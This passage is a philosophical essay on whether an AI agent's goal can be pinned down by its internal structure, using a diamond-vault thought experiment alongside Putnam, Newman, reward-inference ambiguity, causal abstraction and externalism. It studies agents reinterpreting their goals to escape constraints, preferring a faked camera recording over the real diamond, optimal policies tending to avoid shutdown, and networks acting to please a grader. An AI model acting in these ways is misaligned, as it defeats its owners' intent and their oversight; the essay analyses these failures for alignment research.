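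$$\mathrm{Gauge}(C')/\mathrm{Red}(C')\;\cong\;\Phi_R\big(\mathrm{Gauge}(C)\big)$$

Here $\Phi_R$ carries the old symmetries over to the new system, and Red(*C′*) contains the harmless symmetries that come from redundant description. For example, an agent that starts storing every fact twice can swap the copies without changing what its constraints require. McFadzean divides such symmetries out so that the condition allows them. But the formula does this only on the left, so a finite system that already contained a duplicate would violate the condition even if it stayed the same. It makes more sense to read the formula as dividing them out on both sides.

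### No free success

The refinement *R* also translates each old situation into a new one. The other condition, which McFadzean sets out in *Anti-Trivialization Invariant (ATI)* (2025), is

$$S'\subseteq R(S)$$

Every situation that satisfies the new constraints must be the translation of one that satisfied the old ones. An agent may learn that something it counted as a success was not one, but it can't turn a failure into a success by reinterpretation alone. *Adversarial Refinement Attacks* (2025) describes an agent that must avoid a certain harm, comes to believe that the world constantly branches into many versions, and decides that the harm is acceptable in branches with little weight. The condition blocks this because situations with that harm violated the old constraint.

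McFadzean offers a second formula, $R^{-1}(S')\subseteq S$, as equivalent. It requires that any old situation whose translation satisfies the new constraints also satisfied the old ones. The formulas differ when the new model contains a situation that isn't a translation of anything in the old model. The original formula rules out counting such a situation as success, but the second allows it. McFadzean's comments on new situations show that the stricter formula is the intended one.

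### Why McFadzean wants both conditions

In *Failure Theorems* (2025), McFadzean argues that neither condition is enough without the other.

Suppose the vault's agent has the rule "if a visitor is a stranger, keep the door bolted". It invents a mark *Z* that predicts nothing, and changes the rule to "if a visitor is a stranger and has mark *Z*, keep the door bolted". It can now let strangers in by leaving them unmarked. According to McFadzean, the symmetry condition doesn't rule out this change, because the links between the roles are the same and no new symmetry has appeared. The strict satisfaction condition does rule it out, but the second formula would allow it if *R* translated every old situation into its marked counterpart, because the unmarked situations would then have no ancestors.

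This example probably does not prove the theorem, which is about changes that already preserve interpretation in McFadzean's sense. *Interpretation Preservation* (2025) lists the requirements for that, and adding *Z* violates one of them by making constraints easier to satisfy through redefinition alone.

In the other direction, two roles can become interchangeable without any change in which situations count as success. Suppose an agent has two constraints: Alice is safe, and if Alice is safe then Bob is safe. Both hold only when both people are safe. The agent then replaces them with a single constraint, that Alice and Bob are both safe. The same situations satisfy it, but swapping Alice and Bob is now a symmetry. It was not one before, because harm to Alice alone violated the first constraint and harm to Bob alone violated the second.

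McFadzean concludes that any weaker requirement leaves the agent an escape route. But the proof counts every new symmetry and every new success as an escape route, so the conclusion is almost true by definition. The proof doesn't show that all such changes are harmful. Simplifying the rules about Alice and Bob, for example, seems fairly harmless.

### The diamond and the recording

Both conditions take the translation *R* as given. The following test, which is not in McFadzean's papers, checks whether anything in the framework prevents a bad *R*.

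Suppose the agent's old model contains only two situations. In one, the diamond is present and the camera shows it. In the other, the diamond is absent and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The agent's only constraint is that the diamond be present. The agent then learns about recordings, and its new model has three situations. D has the real diamond and F has the recording, as in the simplified vault. In N, the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty pedestal.

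"Present" has split into D and F, because the camera shows a diamond in both. Suppose *R* translates "present" as F and "absent" as N, and the new constraint requires F.

Then *R*(*S*) and *S′* both contain only F, so the satisfaction condition holds. It even works against the owner, because D has no ancestor and so can't count as success. The symmetry condition also holds, since both before and after there is one role, the state of the vault, and one constraint on it, which leaves only the trivial relabelling. An earlier version of the condition, in *Refinement Symmetry Invariant (RSI)* (2025), adds that an old situation satisfies the old constraints if and only if its translation satisfies the new ones. With this *R*, that clause requires the agent to count the recording as success.

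That leaves the requirements for an admissible change in *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* (2025) and *Interpretation Preservation*. The table combines the requirements that overlap.

| Requirement | With "present" translated as F |
|---|---|
| The new model expresses or predicts more and keeps the old distinctions | It adds recordings, and F and N are still distinct |
| The agent can explain its old claims | It inferred "present" from the picture, and F explains the picture |
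| No term has a meaning that is merely asserted | D and F are both built from the stone, the pedestal and the camera |
| No new values appear by fiat | The constraint is the old one, translated |
| Symbols map to their refined counterparts | "Present" has two candidates, and F is one |
| Relations among meanings survive | "Present" still goes with a picture of a diamond |
| Constraints are neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy | F satisfies the constraint, while D and N violate it |
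| Constraints carry over without arbitrary weakening | One situation out of two satisfied the old constraint, and one out of three satisfies the new one |
| Reinterpretation alone doesn't make success easier | A recording may be easier than guarding, but the rule exempts changes that enrich the model |
| The evaluator stays distinct from what it evaluates | The agent tampers with the camera, not with the process that applies the constraint |
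| Constraints apply to hypothetical and uncertain cases | The agent can ask whether a plan would lead to F |

The old model didn't distinguish D from F, so we could call one of them the true counterpart of "present" only by appealing to "what terms really mean". *Candidate Semantic Invariants* rejects any condition that needs such an appeal. So although McFadzean's rules forbid replacing the goal, we can't use them to reject F on the grounds that "present" meant D all along.

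A more promising objection uses the agent's own records. Suppose the new model implies that the real diamond was on its pedestal last Tuesday. Tuesday's log entry, "present", now translates as a report that a recording was playing, which the agent believes is false. But the rules allow old claims to be false once translated, as long as the agent can explain why it made them and why they are false. *Interpretation Preservation* also states that an interpretation can be preserved without being correct about reality.

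A richer old model would exclude some fakes. If it contained the fact that diamonds scratch glass, "present" would have to correspond to a situation in which the thing on the pedestal scratches glass, and a recording can't do that. The requirement that relations survive therefore helps, but only if "scratches glass" keeps its own meaning. It would still not exclude a fake that passed every test in the old model.

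McFadzean might reply that the translation cuts the goal off from the world. *Structural Alignment I* defines trivialization as keeping a goal's words while removing its dependence on the structure in the world that used to constrain success. But F does depend on the world, since somebody has to make the recording and keep it playing. If the structure that used to constrain success was the actual stone, the stone is an external anchor. The translation also doesn't make the agent's predictions worse, since the agent expects the same camera frames whichever situation it calls success.

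### A translation that allows both

The test may seem unfair because it allows *R* only one of D and F. *R* is a function, so it gives each old situation exactly one translation, which is a poor model of learning. If the agent learned about the weather, "present" could become "present on a dry night" or "present on a wet night", but not both. If it became "present on a dry night", the strict satisfaction condition would prevent the agent from ever succeeding in the rain.

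So suppose *R* translates each old situation into a set of new ones, and translates "present" into both D and F. The satisfaction condition now allows three goals: the real diamond, the recording, or either. The owner's goal is one of these, but nothing favours it over the other two.

*The Alignment Target Object (ATO)* (2025) tightens the condition to *S′* = *R*(*S*), which leaves only the third goal. The agent then counts D and F as equally successful and does whichever is easier. The symmetry condition doesn't prevent this, because it concerns relabellings of roles, and D and F are two values of a single role. Extending it to values wouldn't help much, because swapping D with F leaves every violation unchanged, but so does swapping wet nights with dry ones, and the agent has to be allowed to ignore the weather.

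*The Interpretation Operator* contains a safeguard for goals that have lost their meaning. If the agent finds no admissible interpretation, it suspends action towards the goal but keeps improving its model. This safeguard doesn't apply in the vault, where the agent finds too many admissible interpretations. If the agent also suspended action whenever it found more than one, it would stop guarding the diamond when it learned about rain.

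### The case against anchors

A designer could settle the question from outside, for instance with labelled examples of nights when the real diamond was or wasn't there. But McFadzean rejects any appeal to a goal's "true meaning" or "real referents". If the true meaning comes from outside the rules for translating meanings, McFadzean regards it as an authority imposed on the agent. If it comes from within those rules, it reduces to the two conditions.

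The diamond test contradicts the claim about inside meanings. The two conditions allow "present" to mean either D or F, so any fact that decided between them would add something. Calling outside meanings an authority isn't an argument against them. McFadzean's own theorem about fixed goals lists external anchors among the things that could keep a goal's meaning stable, and Structural Alignment excludes them by stipulation. *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* gives a better argument, that the agent must also interpret its sensor readings and that this interpretation will change as it learns. This shows that an anchor can fail, but not that it makes no difference.

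McFadzean is open about other limits. The main paper of the series, *Structural Alignment* (2025), doesn't promise good outcomes, and neither does *Structural Alignment I*. The main paper also leaves open whether any stable set of interpretations corresponds to human values. Within a week, the project's name had changed from Axionic Alignment to Axionic Agency. *Axionic Agency* (2025) explains that a system authorised by destructive parties will act destructively and consistently.

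These warnings mainly concern an agent whose goal is bad from the start. *The Axionic Kernel* (2025) says the framework is meant to provide faithfulness rather than friendliness, and argues that an agent free to reinterpret its goal is worse than one that faithfully pursues a bad goal. It also acknowledges that the framework doesn't solve the problem of how symbols get their meaning. In the diamond test, that problem undermines faithfulness too. The agent starts out guarding a diamond, meets the conditions, and ends up preferring the recording.

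## Why does one structure fit many different goals?

In the diamond test, the old word "present" could mean two different things in the agent's new model. A goal can also be ambiguous when the agent never changes its model and nobody fools its camera. Two arguments support this. In the first, the agent stays the same, but its symbols stand for different things. In the second, the utilities are moved to different states, which produces a different agent with the same structural properties. The two arguments rest on different assumptions.

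### Reinterpreting the agent's symbols

Suppose the guard's model uses the symbols $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for states, and *a* and *b* for actions. We would naturally take $s_1$ to stand for T (a thief at the door), $s_2$ for D (the diamond behind a bolted door) and $s_3$ for F (the diamond gone and a recording playing). The guard gives $s_2$ a utility of 1. Now shift every meaning along by one place, from T to D, from D to F and from F to T:

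| In the guard's model | Ordinary meaning | Shifted meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | T | D |
| $s_2$ | D | F |
| $s_3$ | F | T |
| "*a* leads from … to …" | T to D, D to D, F to F | D to F, F to F, T to T |
| "*b* leads from … to …" | T to F, D to D, F to F | D to T, F to F, T to T |
| "has utility 1" | D | F |

The guard believes that *a* leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$. This is true on the ordinary reading because "T to D" is on the list for *a*, and on the shifted reading because "D to F" is on the shifted list. Everything else in the model is also true on the shifted reading, but the state with utility 1 is now the recording.

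The same thing happens with any permutation *π* of the things in the world. Let *I* be an interpretation that gives each name *c* a thing *I*(*c*) and each predicate *P* a set of things *I*(*P*). Define a new one by

$$I'(c)=\pi(I(c)),\qquad I'(P)=\{\pi(x):x\in I(P)\}$$

Because *π* never sends two things to the same place, *I′*(*c*) is in *I′*(*P*) exactly when *I*(*c*) is in *I*(*P*). So every simple statement keeps its truth value, including statements about relations, which are sets of pairs. All other statements keep their truth values too, because "not" and "and" only combine simple statements, and "every" still ranges over the same things in a different order.

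The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument famous. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, gives an example in which a permutation swaps a man called Billy with the Taj Mahal. "Billy" now refers to the Taj Mahal, and "runs" applies to whatever the permutation puts in the place of a running thing, so if Billy is running, "Billy runs" is still true. The argument would be hard to escape by rejecting the mathematics, since Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, proves the result in a very weak set theory. Button adds that the two interpretations are isomorphic, so no further sentence in the same language can distinguish them.

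Knowing what would be true in other circumstances doesn't settle what a symbol stands for. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes an example of Putnam's in which "cat\*" means cherries in any possible world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. With a matching definition of "mat\*", the sentence "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the same possible worlds as "A cat is on a mat". A guard could therefore be right about every hypothetical burglary and still have symbols that stand for the wrong things.

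### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman raised a closely related problem half a century earlier, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued that we know the qualities of our own experiences but only the structure of the world beyond them. Newman replied that knowing only its structure would tell us almost nothing about that world.

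If a collection of things has as many members as a structure *W*, we can pair the two sets of members one-to-one and call two things in the collection "related" whenever their partners in *W* are related. The collection then has the structure *W*. So if all we know is that *some* relation gives the world this structure, we know only how many things there are.

For example, three spoons in a drawer have the same structure as the vault. We can show this by calling them T, D and F and letting "bolt" be the list of pairs (T, D), (D, D) and (F, F). The relation is only a list, so nothing has to happen to the spoons, whereas in the railway example pulling a lever actually moved a train.

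Newman thought that a rule excluding relations defined only by listing what they connect would be too easy to get around. Suppose we name four events *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and want a relation that connects the first to each of the others and to nothing else. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" does this, and it is not a list. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help either, because if we know only which things relations connect, we cannot compare their importance. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested that it might be something like nearness in space and time.

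*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection. If a theory leaves the meanings of all its terms open, the theory amounts to a claim about how many things there are, as Newman said. If it describes the structure of the relations between things, it is far from trivial, although it doesn't identify the things. An agent's world model is informative only in this second way, and something has to determine which relations it describes.

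### Permuting the goal

The other argument changes the agent instead of the interpretation. Let *g* be a relabelling of states and actions that preserves the transitions of the world model, but not necessarily the utilities. Given a utility function *u*, define a new one by

$$u'(g\cdot s)=u(s)$$

Then *g* matches the agent with *u* to the agent with *u′* and preserves transitions and utilities. It is therefore an isomorphism, so both agents meet the same structural conditions. The guard and the forger are one such pair, and the agents that walk to opposite ends of the corridor are another.

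This argument is weaker than Putnam's because it needs a symmetry. An agent can assign a utility of 1 to any one of the vault's three states and 0 to the others. The guard assigns the 1 to D, the forger assigns it to F, and a third agent assigns it to T, the state with a thief at the door. No symmetry of the vault maps T to D or F, because every action leads away from T, while D and F are final. A structural condition such as "the agent can remain in the state it values" therefore excludes the third agent, but no relational condition can distinguish the guard from the forger.

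Reinterpretation needs no symmetry because it changes the meaning of the actions along with everything else. It is also harder to detect than a permuted goal. When the goal is permuted, the guard sends *bolt* and the forger sends *loop*, so an observer who knows where the wires go can tell them apart. An observer can't do this with reinterpretation because there is only one agent to observe.

### What could fix the meaning?

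Williams points out that the reinterpretation argument depends on the assumption that an interpretation is correct as long as it gives whole sentences the right meanings. Most replies reject this assumption and add a further requirement.

One requirement is that a symbol be causally linked to what it means. On this view, the symbol *a* means bolting because sending it moves the bolt. Putnam (1977) replies in *Realism and Reason* that it is just as puzzling how the word "causes" gets its meaning as how "cat" does. Adding a theory of causal links to the guard's beliefs only adds more sentences, which a permutation can also reinterpret.

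Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks this misses the point, because the symbols must actually have the right causal links, and whether a theory about those links comes out true makes no difference. Lewis accepts that a sceptic can keep asking what the words in each answer refer to, and that no answer will win the argument, but replies that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". This seems right, at least for machines. The wire from *a* either runs to the bolt or it doesn't, and the guard need not have any beliefs about wires. But the wire is an external anchor, so the reply gives up on specifying the goal by internal structure alone.

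Lewis favours a different requirement, based on an idea of the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Some classes of things reflect real similarities in nature, while most are arbitrary collections. The more natural classes are more eligible to be what a word means. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is an object made up of his coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances eligibility against making our beliefs true.

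This deals with the shifted reading of the guard's model, in which *a* means something that leads from D to F, because nothing in the vault does that. It also deals with the spoons. But another reinterpretation swaps D with F and bolting with looping. Every relation it uses is real, so we have to compare how natural the two states themselves are. That might favour the diamond, since a kind of crystal is arguably a more natural class than "whatever puts this picture on the camera". Naturalness would be a less reliable guide for a goal such as the owner's happiness, where a simpler, related quantity might be more natural than the intended one.

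Lewis's reply also relies on something outside the agent. Whether diamonds form a natural class depends on the world, not on the agent's symbols. Lewis himself writes that what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to. Putnam reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He imagines a Twin Earth where people whose insides match ours use the word "water" for a different liquid.

One could instead accept that there is no fact about what the symbols mean, but Williams argues that this would undermine inference, because good reasoning depends on words keeping their meaning from one step to the next. The permutation can also differ from one moment to the next, so there would be no fact about whether $s_2$ meant the same thing when the guard made its plan as when it carried the plan out.

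### Inferring goals from behaviour

AI researchers ran into a similar problem when they tried to learn people's goals by watching them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how far this ambiguity goes. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *π* = *p*(*R*). Now let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function the way *p* treats its opposite. Then

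$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

An owner who competently protects a diamond behaves exactly like one who wants it stolen but always chooses the actions least likely to bring that about. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the policy *π* regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, isn't enough. Any explanation of the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce *π*. A planner that ignores the reward needs little more than that, and so does a perfect planner whose only goal is to do whatever *π* does. The sign-flipped version of the perfect planner is just as simple. The explanation we want is likely to be more complicated, because it also has to separate the person's goals from their mistakes. To find it, an observer needs assumptions about the mistakes people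 make, and those can't come from the behaviour alone.

De Font-Reaulx hopes an AI can use the relations between a person's values to infer some values from others. For example, somebody who wants to avoid flu will usually want a vaccination. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person values. But the relations alone can't tell an AI whether the person wants those outcomes or wants to avoid them. If we reverse every intrinsic value, the formula reverses every derived value too, and all the relations stay the same. The reversed values would describe a person who wants flu, dislikes vaccination because it prevents flu, and gets vaccinated anyway through incompetence. De Font-Reaulx avoids this by assuming that people act effectively to get what they want.

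We need such an assumption even when we can inspect the agent's code. If a program searches for the plan with the lowest number, we call the number a cost, and if it searches for the highest, we call it a reward. We choose these names because we assume the search serves the goal.

The ambiguity is much smaller if we know the planner. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out, for different kinds of data, which reward functions we can't distinguish. Suppose an agent picks better actions more often, according to a known formula, and we know exactly how often it picks each action in every state. The reward function can still differ in two ways.

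One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus on entering a state and takes it back later. With a discount factor *γ* and any function *Φ* of the state, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Let *γ* be 0.9, and let *Φ* be 100 for F and 0 elsewhere. The forger's recording now gets a bonus of 90 on the first night and a penalty of 10 every night after that. The discounted penalties add up to 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90, which cancels the bonus, so the shaping doesn't change which plan is best.

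The other change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose that no night affects the next and that a bolted door keeps the diamond safe nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for a safe diamond and 0 for a theft averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for a safe diamond and 9 for a theft. Two agents with these rewards value bolting equally, but if the lock wears out and holds only half the time, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5. The second agent, which had seemed to care about the diamond, would then have a reason to prefer the worn lock.

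### Any network, any algorithm

Even if behaviour doesn't determine an agent's goal, an inspector might look for the goal inside the network. In a common method called causal abstraction, the inspector tries to map the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) to the variables of a simple algorithm. If changing an activation has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

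Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is trivial if the map can be as complicated as we like. Given five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it:

- the possible inputs can be listed;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output;
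- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and output new activations that produce that result. As with Newman's spoons, most of the match comes from the map rather than the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they also matched networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads a short text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, and has to complete the final words "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. To test a map, the researchers run the network on two sentences, transplant the part of the activations that supposedly holds this variable from one run to the other, and check whether the answer changes as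 the algorithm predicts.

With a sufficiently complex map, the predictions were 100% accurate even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The largest network, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results from the start. Linear maps, which combine activations in fixed proportions, gave nearly perfect results only in the fully trained network.

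There is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which inspectors would miss if they used only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Like Lewis's naturalness, a restriction on the map excludes contrived matches but needs a justification from outside the definition. Testing the map on new data is more promising. When the test sentences contained names that the map hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low. Such a test exposes a map that has merely memorised its examples, though it can't show that a map which passes has found the right algorithm.

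A successful match therefore gives an inspector of the vault only weak evidence about motives, unless something limits how flexible the map can be. One network may bolt the door to protect the diamond, while another may bolt it because it predicts that a grader will approve. If the two networks act alike on every input, an inspector with a flexible enough map could match either algorithm to both.

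### What most goals have in common

We can also use permutations to predict behaviour. If nearly all the permuted versions of a goal lead to the same action, we can expect that action without knowing the goal. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues used this idea to prove that optimal policies tend to keep many options available.

Suppose the vault's agent can either shut down, which leads to a final state called Off, or stay on and then choose between D and F. There are six ways to assign the utilities 1, ½ and 0 to the three final states. Off has the highest utility in two of them, so the agent shuts down in those two and stays on in the other four.

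In general, each goal that favours shutting down can be paired with one that favours staying on, by swapping the utilities of Off and D. No two goals get the same partner, so at least as many goals favour staying on as shutting down. The guard and the forger, for example, want different things but both stay on. Turner and colleagues extend this argument to much larger decision problems, where the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of all those that follow another.

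The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a trained network may not act optimally for any simple goal. It also counts permuted goals, but designers and training processes don't choose goals by shuffling utilities. The count depends on the agent's ontology. If the model distinguished ten ways of being off and let the agent choose among them, there would be twelve final states, and shutting down would be best for five-sixths of the possible orderings.

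## Does what an agent wants depend on its surroundings?

Semantic externalists think that most symbols have definite meanings, and that facts outside the thinker help to determine them. This claim is more moderate than the permutation argument, which, taken alone, would allow a symbol to mean almost anything. Philosophers developed externalism for human speakers in the 1970s, and several have recently applied it to machines.

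### Water, names and arthritis

Hilary Putnam's best-known example, from 1975, is a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Suppose Oscar, who lived on Earth then, had a double on Twin Earth who matched him in every internal respect (ignoring the water in their bodies). Oscar's word "water" still referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, so they wanted different liquids when they were thirsty.

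Saul Kripke made a similar argument about names. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, quote his example of somebody who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but couldn't tell him apart from other physicists. This person can still talk about Feynman, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since Feynman's parents gave it to him. Kripke adds that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the previous speaker did. Somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

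Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a difference between communities is enough to change what a person believes or wants. A patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Now imagine that his body and his past are exactly the same, but the people around him also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. What he tells the doctor could then be true, because his word refers to a different group of conditions. If he wants a cure for "arthritis", the conditions he wants cured depend on which community he lives in.

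Putnam's most extreme example, from 1981, is a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. Putnam argues that the brain's word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, because the brain has never had a connection with one. At most, the word refers to images of trees, or to whatever in the program produces them. If a brain was removed from its body only yesterday, its word "tree" still refers to trees, because it learned the word among real ones.

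### The argument from duplicates

These examples suggest an argument against specifying an agent's goal by structure alone:

1. Two agents can be exact internal duplicates and still have goals about different things.
2. If a structural condition is true of an agent, it is true of every internal duplicate of that agent.
3. Therefore, no set of structural conditions can fix what an agent's goal is about.

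The conclusion follows because any conditions that fixed what the goal is about would have to be true of one duplicate and false of the other. Premise 2 is hard to dispute. It also holds for interface-fixed conditions, and even for a complete physical description of the agent's chips, so examining the agent's internals in more detail won't help. The guard and the forger differed internally because their utilities were attached to different states, whereas these duplicates are internally identical.

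Premise 1 doesn't depend on exotic chemistry. Suppose a factory sends identical guards to banks in Oslo and Zurich. Each protects the diamond in front of its own camera, so if a thief takes the Zurich diamond, only the Zurich guard has failed. An internalist can accept this and reply that, in another sense, both guards have the goal of protecting whatever stone is in front of the camera. This reply is reasonable for two ordinary banks but harder to apply when the surroundings change completely.

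### From the simulator to the vault

Suppose the designers train the guard in a simulator, which stores the diamond's location in a variable *d* and uses that variable to draw the camera frames. After a million simulated nights, they copy the guard onto a computer in a real vault and connect it to a real camera and bolt, without changing anything inside the guard. What does the guard want now?

If the guard is like Putnam's brain, its symbol for a safe diamond has always referred to a certain value of *d*. Moving the guard to the real vault doesn't change that history, so on its first night there it still wants *d* to have that value, and it mistakes the real vault for the simulated one.

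Another philosopher, Gareth Evans, thought that reference could shift over time. On his account, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. As Cappelen and Dever explain, he imagined a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Years later a stranger settles there, and the villagers take him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the man who left, but it comes to refer to the newcomer as the villagers learn more about him. Similarly, the real diamond could gradually replace *d* as the subject of the guard's goal, as long as the guard keeps learning. This might never happen if the designers freeze the guard's weights before installing it.

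What an agent wants might also depend on what its designers meant. Cappelen and Dever describe a programmer, Pat, who is training a program to recognise risky borrowers. When she runs out of real records, she invents some customers and labels them. There is no fact about whether an invented customer would have repaid a loan, so the program might learn to represent what the customers labelled risky have in common, which may only be that Pat considers them risky. Or it might represent being risky, which is what Pat meant the label to indicate. For the guard, the first answer corresponds to a value of *d* and the second to a safe diamond. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people settle on a way of interpreting these systems.

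We can't settle the question by watching what the guard does. Suppose the simulator is still running on a server down the hall, and somebody tells the guard about it. If the guard wants *d* to have the right value, it should go and protect the server, but if it wants the diamond to be safe, it should stay. Its internal state and observations determine which it does, so an internal duplicate with a different past, such as one that arose by chance in a real vault, would react to the same message in the same way. Once we know the guard's internal state and inputs, knowing what its symbols refer to doesn't help us predict its next action.

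### What duplicates share

In 1980 Jerry Fodor based a research policy for psychology on this point and called it methodological solipsism. If the mind is a kind of computer, it processes symbols according to their form, and what a symbol refers to can affect the process only by affecting that form. Fodor concluded that psychologists should explain behaviour by describing mental states in ways that apply equally to duplicates. On this view, Oscar and his double reach for a glass for the same psychological reason, and the chemistry of its contents adds nothing to the explanation. By the same reasoning, someone predicting what the guard will do about the server should study the guard's internal structure.

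Fodor later proposed that duplicates also share a kind of meaning, known as narrow content. It is a rule that takes a thinker's surroundings and returns what the thinker's symbol refers to there. If *σ* is the thinker's internal state and *w* the surroundings, we can write

$$N_\sigma(w)=\text{what the symbol refers to in }w$$

Oscar and his double have the same *σ* and therefore the same rule, but the rule gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. This is consistent with everything Putnam claimed about the two planets. Fodor himself eventually gave up narrow content because he decided that psychology could do without it.

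David Chalmers developed the idea further in his two-dimensional account of meaning. We can imagine XYZ in rivers in two ways. If it turned out that the liquid in our own rivers had been XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ. But given that our rivers contain H₂O, a distant river of XYZ is not a river of water. This table covers both cases:

| Liquid in the speaker's own rivers | Does "water" apply to H₂O anywhere? | Does "water" apply to XYZ anywhere? |
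|---|---|---|
| H₂O | Yes | No |
| XYZ | No | Yes |

Oscar and his double share the whole table, and where each lives determines which row applies to him. For Chalmers, the rule depends on how the thinker would judge, after ideal reflection, if given a full description of the surroundings. The thinker doesn't have to be able to put the rule into words, so an agent's internal state could determine a rule that nobody knows how to write down.

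### What could a designer guarantee with such a rule?

Suppose an inspector manages to read the guard's rule from its internal state. The guard's goal is about the state that its *bolt* command leads to and in which the camera shows a certain picture. The rule then gives these results:

| Surroundings | What the goal is about |
|---|---|
| The vault as designed | The diamond behind a bolted door |
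| A vault that has always held a perfect fake | The fake behind a bolted door |
| The simulator | A value of *d* |
| The vault with its wires crossed | A recording, with the diamond gone |

The designer can therefore guarantee that if the surroundings are as planned, the goal is about the diamond. This is useful because it may be easier to have a jeweller examine the stone and an electrician check the wires than to teach an agent what a diamond is. But both checks are of facts outside the agent, so the conclusion of the duplicates argument still stands. The rule also needs a starting point. Chalmers marks a particular individual and time in each possible world, and for the guard it is the place where its wires end.

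What the agent's goal is about also depends on when the agent applies the rule. If the guard applied it afresh every night, it could change what its goal was about by changing its surroundings. For example, it could cross the wires itself, and its goal would then be about the recording. Chalmers's account suggests a way to prevent this. "Water" refers to the liquid in our rivers, but filling the rivers with XYZ tomorrow would not turn XYZ into water. The guard could similarly apply its rule once, to the surroundings in which it starts work, and judge every later plan by whatever the rule picked out then. This extends Dewey's repair for wireheading from utility functions to reference. An inspector could in principle check whether an agent works this way, because that depends only on its internal structure, but the check would not reveal whether the wires were already crossed on the first night.

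### Content from selection

Teleosemantics is a form of externalism on which a state represents whatever selection shaped it to track. Cats can represent birds, for example, because ancestors that could ate better and had more kittens. Training plays a similar role for a neural network. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a network's states refer to the world if learning selected them for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. A camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. On this view, installing the guard in a real vault doesn't by itself change what its states are about, though further training there could.

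The standard objection to teleosemantics comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, but no process of selection produced it, so the theory implies that its thoughts are about nothing, which seems absurd. Some defenders reply that the theory explains what representation is in actual creatures and need not fit our intuitions about impossible coincidences.

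The same case arises for machines if a network's random starting weights happen to be identical to the trained guard's. According to teleosemantics, this network has no goal about diamonds, but it would protect a diamond exactly as well as the trained guard. So a guard can be safe without having the right content in the teleosemantic sense, although in practice nobody could get such weights without training.

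Fodor raised a different problem. A frog snaps at flies, but if all the small, dark, flying things in its environment are flies, its evolutionary history doesn't settle whether it represents flies or small, dark, flying things. Training can leave the same ambiguity. If the diamond was safe on every training night when the camera showed a diamond, selection favoured tracking the diamond and tracking the camera image equally.

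Abram Demski uses a version of teleosemantics to think about AI, in which a symbol means what somebody or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and its territory each carry information about the other, but the map is about the territory, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the land. Demski also uses this definition to describe deception. If an agent chose all its statements for their effects and never for their accuracy, those statements would have no meaning in this sense. Demski doesn't think every goal-directed agent must behave this way, since an agent can adopt accuracy as a subgoal, and suggests asking how AI systems could join a community that keeps its language accurate.

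Goals complicate this picture because an agent adjusts its beliefs to fit the world but tries to make the world fit its goals. Demski has acknowledged focusing on beliefs. The account can still apply to the guard, because the guard's utility function uses symbols from its world model. If training shaped the symbol $s_2$ to track the diamond, a utility of 1 on $s_2$ is about the diamond. But if training rewarded the guard for pleasing a human rater, $s_2$ may have come to track the rater's approval.

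### Do language models' words refer?

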